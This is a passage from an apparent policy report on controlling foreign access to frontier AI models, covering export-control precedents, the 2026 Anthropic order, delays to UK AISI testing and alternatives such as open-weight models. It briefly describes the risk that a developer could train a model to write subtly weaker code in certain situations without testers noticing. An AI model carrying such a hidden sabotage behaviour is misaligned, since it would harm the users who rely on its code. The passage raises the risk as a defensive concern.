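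Britain kept most of the data-protection rules after leaving the EU but dropped the geo-blocking regulation, so it has more freedom here. Checking organisations instead of each employee would avoid many of the difficulties in all four places, but it would exclude people who work alone.

### Reporting misuse, enforcement and re-supply

If a provider bans an attacker, the attacker can open an account with a company in another country the next day. To prevent this, providers and governments have to share information about misuse, and the companies that share it need some protection against leaks and punishment.

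The AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. American reporting is mostly voluntary. A bill described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, but not require them to. Britain's planned cybersecurity law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but this duty would not cover developers whose models were used in the attacks. Japan's AI law of 2025 calls on companies to cooperate with the government but has no penalties for refusing.

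The governments also have to share information with each other. All four belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, which could agree on a common report format. Reports in that format could describe the technique and the type of harm without naming the user, so privacy law would restrict sharing only when police needed a name.

Enforcement needs two kinds of staff. Export officials know how to investigate a shell company, but most of them can't judge whether a new filter blocks exploits. AI institutes can test the filter but have little experience of tracing customers. The EU has trouble combining these skills because the AI Office in Brussels does the testing, while national authorities issue export licences and punish violations. An applicant could also look for the most lenient of the 27 national offices. Britain has a strong testing institute, AISI, and the latest British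 budget put £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier models and defending hospitals and schools (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But AISI has no legal power to demand a model or withdraw one.

Finally, partners need a rule on re-supply, which for a hosted model usually means a customer passing on its access. American export rules continue to apply to an item after it leaves the country. Under the November chip rule, even a later change in how a foreign data centre uses its chips can require a licence, whether or not its present owner took part in the original sale. The other three jurisdictions rely more on conditions attached to the original licence. To write a common rule, partners would have to decide, for example, whether a Japanese security company with access to a restricted model may use it to test a client in Vietnam. Letting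 the company give the client a report but not the model's raw answers might be a reasonable compromise.

### How Wassenaar controlled intrusion software

Wassenaar members tried to write a common control on hacking tools in December 2013, when they agreed to restrict products used with "intrusion software". They were worried about companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

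The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then take data or make a program run somebody else's instructions. Members controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate this intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Spyware fits this description, and so does a lot of defensive work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it is real, then sends the exploit and an explanation to the software's maker. If the researcher is in Texas and the maker is in Germany, the explanation could be a controlled export.

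Countries then applied the same text very differently. The EU added it to its list at the end of 2014. In May 2015 BIS proposed a strict American version that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The proposal drew more than 260 comments, many of them hostile, and Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. BIS dropped the proposal, and the US government asked Wassenaar to change the text. In Japan, HP withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest where researchers would have demonstrated new flaws, because of the risk of breaking export rules. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak exposed the company's customers.

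The control caused trouble for people who reported flaws, while a company it was aimed at kept exporting legally. Katie Moussouris, who later assessed Amazon's report on Fable 5, advised the American delegation during the renegotiation. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the part on operating intrusion software so that it covered only tools for commanding and controlling that software. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than seven years after the European one.

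Experts found the mistake in the original control, and governments corrected it. The new version is much better because it exempts a purpose that an exporter can document. But the correction took four years, and a frontier model's lead over open-weight models lasts about six months. Partners who want a common AI control therefore need to start negotiating its basic exceptions before a dangerous model appears.

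### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) to govern which countries could get advanced AI. The framework tightened the rules on chips and added the first control on the weights of some closed models. It also divided the world into three tiers, as Winter-Levy (2025) explains in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*.

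| Tier | Countries | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Two | Most of the world | About 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, or double with an American agreement |
| Three | Adversaries such as China | Effectively none |

Companies in the middle tier could get more chips if they promised to meet security standards and not to use the chips to violate human rights. The weights of the most powerful closed models could go to the first two tiers only if the host met security requirements. Hosts had a year to prepare before these requirements applied.

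The control on weights sensibly exempted open-weight models, and its threshold for closed ones would rise automatically as open models improved. This would have kept the rule from restricting models that were no better than what anyone could download. However, the threshold was based on computing power used in training rather than ability, and the rule did not control the use of hosted models.

The tiers caused more trouble. The middle tier covered most NATO members and 17 of the EU's 27 countries, including Poland and Portugal. Goods and companies move freely within the single market, but a cloud company in Germany could buy chips without a cap while its branch across the Polish border was in a capped country. The European Commission objected publicly on the day the rule came out.

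A country's tier also didn't depend directly on its controls. Poland could not join the top tier just by passing a law as strict as Germany's. A middle-tier government could get a larger allowance by reaching an agreement with Washington, which gave it a reason to bargain but little reason to build its own control system.

Supporters could fairly argue that fixed tiers were practical. The US had spent months negotiating chip sales to the United Arab Emirates, and it couldn't repeat that for every country. Companies can also use a published list to see where they can build. But a government can publish a list and still let countries earn a place on it.

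The main part of the rule was never tested. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days to comply, but the Trump administration announced two days before that deadline that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes confusion in the industry that BIS was still clearing up a year later. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule deleted most of the original rule, including the classification for model weights. A partner that had copied that classification into its own law would now be the only country using it.

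### Exemptions for partners with equivalent controls

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced licence requirements for quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and a few other technologies, with an exception that rewards partners for their own controls. Under this exception, called Implemented Export Controls, a company needs no licence to send one of these items to a country that has introduced an equivalent control on it.

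BIS decides which countries qualify for each item and publishes the results in a table. A country can qualify for one machine and not for another, so a disagreement about quantum computers doesn't hold up trade in chip equipment. Japan and Britain were among the first to qualify. The countries had worked out similar controls outside Wassenaar, where Russia, as a member, can block any decision.

AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has a more demanding arrangement. Congress offered Australia and Britain an exemption from most American arms-export licences if their own export-control systems were comparable. In April 2024 the State Department found that they were not yet comparable. It approved both countries in August, and the exemption began on 1 September.

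Australia had to change its law to qualify for the AUKUS exemption. The changes made it a crime to give controlled military or dual-use technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit, and to pass some of it from one foreign country to another. The law exempts Britons and Americans. The AUKUS exemption covers only approved organisations in the three countries and excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies. Exporters must also keep records of what they send.

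This shows that a partner will accept quite intrusive rules if the benefit is large and certain enough. But Australian universities worried that the rules would require permits for ordinary work with Chinese or Indian colleagues, and the government added exceptions for fundamental research. Another drawback is that the exemption relies on American officials to judge whether a partner qualifies.

For AI, the item-by-item exception is probably the better model. Suppose the US required foreign organisations to get a licence before using an exploit-writing function above some published level of ability. It could exempt organisations in any country that checked applicants, punished resale and reported misuse. Countries could qualify for this exemption without agreeing with the US on controls for biology. A shared list of approved organisations, as in AUKUS, would also be useful because a British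 water company's supplier would need only one check.

Governments can recognise a partner's controls somewhat earlier for hosted AI than for chip-making machines, because a provider can close a hosted account within minutes, whereas a delivered machine stays with the buyer. If the controls turn out to be weak, governments can withdraw the partner's exemption. But a partner will not spend years building a control system in return for access that Washington can cancel overnight, so the exemption should include a notice period for everything except emergencies.

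### A test for a proposed control

A government can check a planned control against six questions before asking partners to match it:

1. Could a partner write the same capability into its own law without naming a company or using a secret threshold?
2. Would the control still make sense if every partner adopted it?
3. Does each partner have legal power over the act in question, whether that is downloading a model, using it or reselling access?
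4. Can providers make the necessary checks without breaking local law?
5. When a user is caught misusing the capability, who tells the other countries, and how quickly?
6. May an approved user serve customers in a third country?

The June order against Anthropic fails the first two. It described no capability, so a British minister who wanted to help would have had nothing to put into a regulation. If Britain, Japan and the EU had each barred foreigners from their best models, they would have shut out one another's security teams as well as the Americans'. A rule about what people do with a model does not have this effect, even if every country copies it.

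The Diffusion Rule does better on the first question because its threshold was public, but it does poorly on the second because every country would draw up its own list of friendly countries. The original Wassenaar control passes both, but it would have failed a seventh question that applies to any restriction, whether defenders can still do their work.

Controls that look equivalent on paper may not be equally effective, as Italy's licence for Hacking Team showed. Governments could measure effectiveness directly by having testers submit false applications for a restricted function, say 200 in each of two countries. If 10 succeed in one country and 14 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the countries can recognise each other's approvals even if one checks passports and the other checks company records. If 60 succeed in the second country, it needs to fix its checks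 before the first recognises its approvals. Testers could also try to buy access from resellers.

Partners don't all have to meet the same standard on everything. A country that hosts no frontier models mainly needs to identify its organisations reliably and act against resale, and doesn't need powers to withdraw a model. Asking every partner to build a full regulator would exclude many countries whose hospitals and power companies need protection, without stopping many more attackers.

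### The San Francisco Declaration and the Manchester Compact

*G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (Li, 2026) describes how the question of who may use frontier models reached the G7 in June 2026. International efforts since then have focused on other problems.

In November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of an American-led initiative on AI supply chains called Pax Silica. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. The declaration aims to prevent unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

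The signatories could use the working groups to agree on end-user checks and re-supply. But no EU country signed, and several signatories are outside Wassenaar, so they don't start from the same list of controlled goods. Signing didn't exempt countries from US controls either. The new chip rule that BIS filed on 16 November, the day news of the declaration appeared, added a licence requirement for Singapore.

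Britain wants a wider agreement, and on 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should be a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

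Only that last phrase directly concerns access. The proposal doesn't specify who counts as a bad actor, which capabilities to restrict, or whether hospitals and banks in countries that follow the rules would keep their access. These omissions are not surprising, because the proposal is mainly about keeping humans in control of AI systems. Its guardrails on incident reports and independent checks would still help with access controls, because partners need both.

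Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. This is clearly right for loss of control, since a dangerous system could come from either country, but it creates a problem for access. The G20 includes China and Russia, whose military intelligence services were the stated reason for the June order. Its members might agree to keep hacking tools from criminals and terrorists, but they won't agree on a list of trusted governments, so a smaller group will have to set those rules.

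Britain couldn't yet run a compatible control, even if its partners agreed on one, because it has no specific power to order a company to restrict a hosted model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Waiting makes it easier to write a law that matches its partners', but leaves Britain without this power in the meantime.

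AISI may make the most useful contribution. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A public standard for testing hacking ability would give partners the shared definition they lack, and they could use it without waiting for the compact.

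## What happens when allies are left out?

AISI can write a good testing standard only if developers let it test their newest models, but in September 2026 the White House asked developers to delay its access. Three months earlier, the order against Anthropic had cut off friendly and hostile governments alike. Yet the US government briefed the UK government when AI companies found weaknesses in widely used encryption. How much an ally loses depends on what it needed the model for and whether it can protect itself without that model.

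### The G7 asks for an exemption

The G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the June order. Keir Starmer's government had already spent the weekend lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, and the White House reportedly replied that there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) reports that an administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because the restrictions were meant to protect American technology. That makes sense if the aim was to keep the models inside the United States, but Lutnick's letter had given a different reason, the threat from hostile military intelligence services. Exempting a vetted British power company would add little to that threat. The News International's *Why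 did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes that the order treated the other six G7 members alike, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington.

The refusal was less final than it sounded. According to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, three diplomatic sources said the summit discussed opening the models to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Several delegations raised the idea with Lutnick over dinner. At a lunch two days later, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports no binding outcome.

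The reports of the refusal and of the talks about trusted partners both rely on anonymous sources, and the question was no longer urgent once Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. But the allies had learned that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight and that asking as allies would not restore it quickly.

### AISI has to wait

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official explained that the developers are American companies and that the White House wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners got the models.

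Anthropic appears to have agreed. It released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, did not give it to AISI, and said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners. So both foreign defenders and foreign testers had to wait for access.

It is less clear which other models AISI missed. Stan names only Mythos 5.1, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, and reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

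On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. On 1 December, AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is consistent with a reversal.

American agencies could have tested the models early without making AISI wait. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned release. If the US government takes the first 30 days, the longest period in Executive Order 14409, AISI has ten days left. If both test at once, each has 40 days, the release date doesn't move, and the Americans lose only their head start over the British.

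That head start has some value, because a strong model may find unknown flaws in American networks during testing, and a foreign government that ran the tests would learn about those flaws too. But AISI mostly tests models on networks it has built itself, so the two governments could have agreed to keep real American systems out of the tests.

### Testing, defence and ordinary use

RUSI distinguishes between access for governments that want to assess a model, for independent evaluators, and for defenders who use the model to fix their own systems. AISI is a government body that does the work of an evaluator. This may explain part of the September dispute, because developers had treated AISI as an evaluator while Washington treated it as a foreign partner.

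The effects of a cut-off are easier to compare by what people do with the model.

| Use | Who needs access | What kind of access | What an ally loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | One institute | The model with safeguards off, for some weeks before release | Early warning, and a say in repairs |
| Defence | Software makers, utilities and cyber agencies | The model with fewer safeguards, for months | Time to fix flaws before attackers find them |
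| Ordinary use | Anyone | The public model, for as long as they rely on it | Work in progress, and trust in the supplier |

Testing involves the fewest people, so it adds the least risk of a leak. It also needs to happen before release. AISI can still test a model afterwards, but by then attackers can use it too, and the developer has to fix any weak safeguards while customers are using the model.

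Losing access for defence does the most damage, as it did with Project Glasswing, when the excluded organisation owns code that many others run.

Ordinary users can usually switch to another model, but switching may take time and money. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, the lawyer Fiona Phillips contrasts the June order with chip controls, which generally set out restrictions in advance so companies can write their contracts around them. Chris Newton-Smith, head of the compliance company IO, adds that many businesses depend on models from a few providers, and that hardly anyone had tested what would happen if one disappeared. The article's advice to treat a model like any other outside supplier is sensible. A British law firm that keeps a second provider ready could get through an 18-day cut-off fairly easily, but a water company's security team might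 find no other provider with anything as good as Mythos.

### How Washington handled the encryption weaknesses

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies, working independently, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so nobody can patch them like a programming mistake. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers.

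The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and have not published their methods. They also strengthened their models' safeguards against helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

American agencies warned the public on 2 December without naming the companies or the affected algorithms. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" (Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, because a weakness can be serious without being easy to exploit yet. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several kinds of encryption that the government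 had not approved anyway. An attacker who read the list would therefore have learned little about which kinds the companies had found to be weak.

Britain had heard about the discovery through classified channels. On 3 December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The NCSC's head backed the American advisory and urged organisations to act.

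In this case the United States put itself first without leaving its ally unprotected. Britain could start or speed up its repairs without the unreleased models or the method of attack, because the new encryption standards were already public. But nobody can fix a flaw in one company's industrial controller without knowing where it is.

Even so, Britain depended on what the Americans chose to tell it. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. The NCSC may simply have judged that the danger was distant, but outsiders can't tell how much evidence it had for that judgement.

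The NSA both spies and protects against spying, so allies also have reason to wonder what it will do with a method for breaking encryption. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the companies had been talking to the agency since the summer and that the administration asked them to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did. *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (Lausson, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA wanted to take over the research itself. Officials fear that China could steal the work, which is a good reason to limit who has it, but an agency that wanted to read other countries' messages might also want to limit access.

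The months between the first talks and the public warning also matter. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Upgrading now will not protect anything they recorded over the summer. However, the agencies needed some time to check the findings, and Axios reports that the NSA warned the public earlier than even the companies had expected.

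### The case for putting one's own country first

Giving a model to fewer recipients lowers the risk of a leak. If each government that gets a model has a 2% chance of letting it reach an adversary, the total risk is 2% with one government and about 18% with ten. This is a strong argument against giving an unreleased model to every friendly country, but a much weaker one against sharing it with one testing institute, which would raise the risk from 2% to about 4%.

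Keeping allies out also does nothing to stop spies from stealing directly from developers rather than through a careless ally. Constantin notes a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers.

A government can also use a head start to fix its own systems. The head start helps most with problems that no software company can repair, such as exposed passwords or a poorly segmented military network. It helps less with flaws in commercial software, because customers in France get a Windows fix on the same day as customers in Texas.

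Access can also be a bargaining tool. In *Cut Off*, an essay written before the June order, the AI policy writer Leicht observes that the Trump administration uses American leverage in one area to settle disputes in another, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. Leicht expected it to eventually use control over frontier models in the same way. Such a threat works best while allies have no substitute, but each threat gives them another reason to find one.

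Serving domestic customers first also has a commercial argument behind it. Leicht points out that frontier models, unlike ordinary software, need a lot of computing power for every additional user. When chips are scarce, giving a Danish company access can mean giving an American company less. Building more data centres would weaken this argument but not the security arguments.

### What the excluding country loses

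Americans run a lot of software and equipment that foreigners make. If Siemens, a German company, can't use the best model to check its industrial controllers for security flaws, American factories that use them remain exposed. The same is true of open-source projects, whose maintainers live all over the world. A government that wants to protect its own power stations therefore has to give some foreign suppliers access, whatever it thinks of their governments.

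A country that excludes its allies also loses the outside testing they provide. Without results such as AISI's from the Zero Energy range, the public would depend much more on the developers' own accounts.

A second team also finds flaws the first one misses. Suppose two teams each discover 60% of a model's serious jailbreaks, independently of each other. Together they discover 84%, so the share left for attackers to find drops from 40% to 16%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because testers often think of the same attacks. But safeguards that AISI helps to improve also protect Americans, and the United States doesn't pay for that help.

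### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI calls the events of June securitisation, in which a government presents an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group should settle it outside normal politics. The think tank accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but it objects to secret decisions about access and predicts three effects.

*Fragmentation* means that every company and government invents its own categories of access. Security researchers told RUSI they did not always understand what access a developer had given them or how freely they could test the model. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining it, and companies hesitate to give the EU's AI Office more access because it also regulates them. The September dispute fits this prediction, since British testers could lose access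 to Anthropic's latest model because their access had always been voluntary and there was no agreed standard for what they should get.

RUSI expects exclusion from American models to push other countries towards their own models or open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Leicht had predicted that American security agencies would see a model first, followed by trusted American companies and then vetted foreign ones, with the general public getting a limited version some months later. Access to Mythos 5.1 followed part of this sequence. But exclusion has been less complete than RUSI feared, because the White House lifted the June controls, reportedly dropped its request about AISI, and told Britain about the encryption weaknesses.

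*Capture* happens when a government can shape what a company does because the company has to negotiate alone. RUSI considers this the most serious risk. Developers want government contracts, early cooperation can help win them, and a company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a poor position to refuse government requests. If the whole industry had a published standard, each company could cite it when officials ask for more than it requires.

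Later events provide some support for this. Axios reported that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Anthropic's apparent agreement to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI is further support, although the company may also have thought the request reasonable. The joint statement on cryptography is evidence against complete capture. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is hard to reconcile with the pause the administration had reportedly requested.

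RUSI proposes starting with a few published rules on what triggers a government review and what makes someone a trusted partner, and developing formal standards later. It would also apply ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. These rules would have been useful in September, because "until the US has tested it" had no published time limit.

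### Models built at home

Countries had started looking for alternatives well before June, so it would be a mistake to credit the cut-offs with all of them.

| Response | Under way before 12 June 2026? | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-grown models | Yes, in many regions | Ordinary use | Cost, and distance from the frontier |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Ordinary use and much defensive work | About half a year behind in hacking |
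| Legal promises from cloud companies | Yes, since 2025 | Ordinary use | Courts are slow |
| Data centres in exchange for access | Only as a proposal | Defence and ordinary use | Weak against a sudden order |

The June order gave regional and national AI projects a better argument for funding. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026, and RUSI lists similar projects in Southeast Asia, Africa, India and the Middle East. The European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes plans for European AI tools and computing, became public around the time of the cut-off, but it would have taken many months to prepare, so the order can't have caused it. RUSI also reports that a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had just announced plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The companies probably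 began talking before 12 June too.

During an American cut-off, an ally could use its own model to keep hospitals' office work and government translation running, even if that model weren't the best in the world.

Mythos is much harder to replace for finding flaws in hardened software. The developer would have to keep paying for new frontier models to stay current, and Washington can restrict the sale of the chips it needs. Leicht doubts that middle powers can solve the problem by building frontier systems today but wants them to keep some ability to build as a last resort. AISI also can't learn from a national model what the next American model will do, although the engineers who build it may become better testers.

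### Open-weight models, including Chinese ones

Nobody can switch off a model that a country has downloaded, and many countries had chosen downloadable models before June. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Huawei has marketed DeepSeek to African and Latin American customers. Further American cut-offs would probably increase demand for Chinese models, even though the policy is partly meant to preserve an American lead over China.

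A model half a year behind the frontier is good enough for many defensive jobs, such as checking whether a company has left passwords in its code. The lag matters most for well-defended targets, where an ally that relied only on open models would be half a year behind attackers using frontier models.

Using Chinese models brings other risks. A developer could train a model to write subtly weaker code in certain situations, and testers might not notice. Running the model offline prevents it from sending data to China but doesn't remove this danger. China could also stop its companies from publishing new weights, leaving users with a model that slowly goes out of date. A cautious government could test open models from several countries and check important code with more than one model.

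### Data-centre sites and energy for guaranteed access

Leicht proposes that allies offer the large American cloud companies what they need for new data centres, either cheap electricity or simply a connection to enough of it. In return, the companies would sign contracts guaranteeing that those countries always get frontier capabilities.

Two threats are supposed to enforce the deal. If the companies break it, the country can withdraw the cheap power and leave them with an expensive building they can't use. If the US government forces them to break it, they will lobby it to reverse the decision. The deal would also add computing power, which reduces the shortage that causes foreign customers to be served last.

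How well Leicht's deal works depends on how long the cut-off lasts. Suppose a data centre earns its owner $3 billion a year. Losing power for 18 days would cost the owner about $150 million, and few executives would risk criminal prosecution to avoid that loss. A permanent exclusion would cost $3 billion every year, which would give the owner a strong reason to fight it in Washington. The deal could therefore help against a slow policy of keeping the best models at home, but it would probably not have kept Fable 5 running in London on 12 June.

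The data centre's owner may also not be the model's developer. A cloud company can't promise Anthropic's next model unless Anthropic joins the contract. A government might hesitate to cut off the power, because that would hurt local businesses that use the same data centre. The developer would also want proof that a foreign data centre could protect its model weights from spies. Leicht acknowledges that many countries have hardly begun to consider this kind of security.

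Microsoft had already offered a simpler guarantee after the American tariff announcements of April 2025, when it promised to go to court if any government ordered it to stop cloud operations in Europe. A lawsuit could matter in a long dispute, but the dispute over the June order ended without a ruling.

Countries with spare electricity and good sites could ask for a lot under Leicht's plan. Those with expensive power or crowded grids would have to offer something else, such as a testing institute whose results American developers want, or a supplier whose equipment American factories can't do without. They could include a fixed number of days of testing access before each release in the same contract, so that their testers no longer depended on a developer's goodwill.
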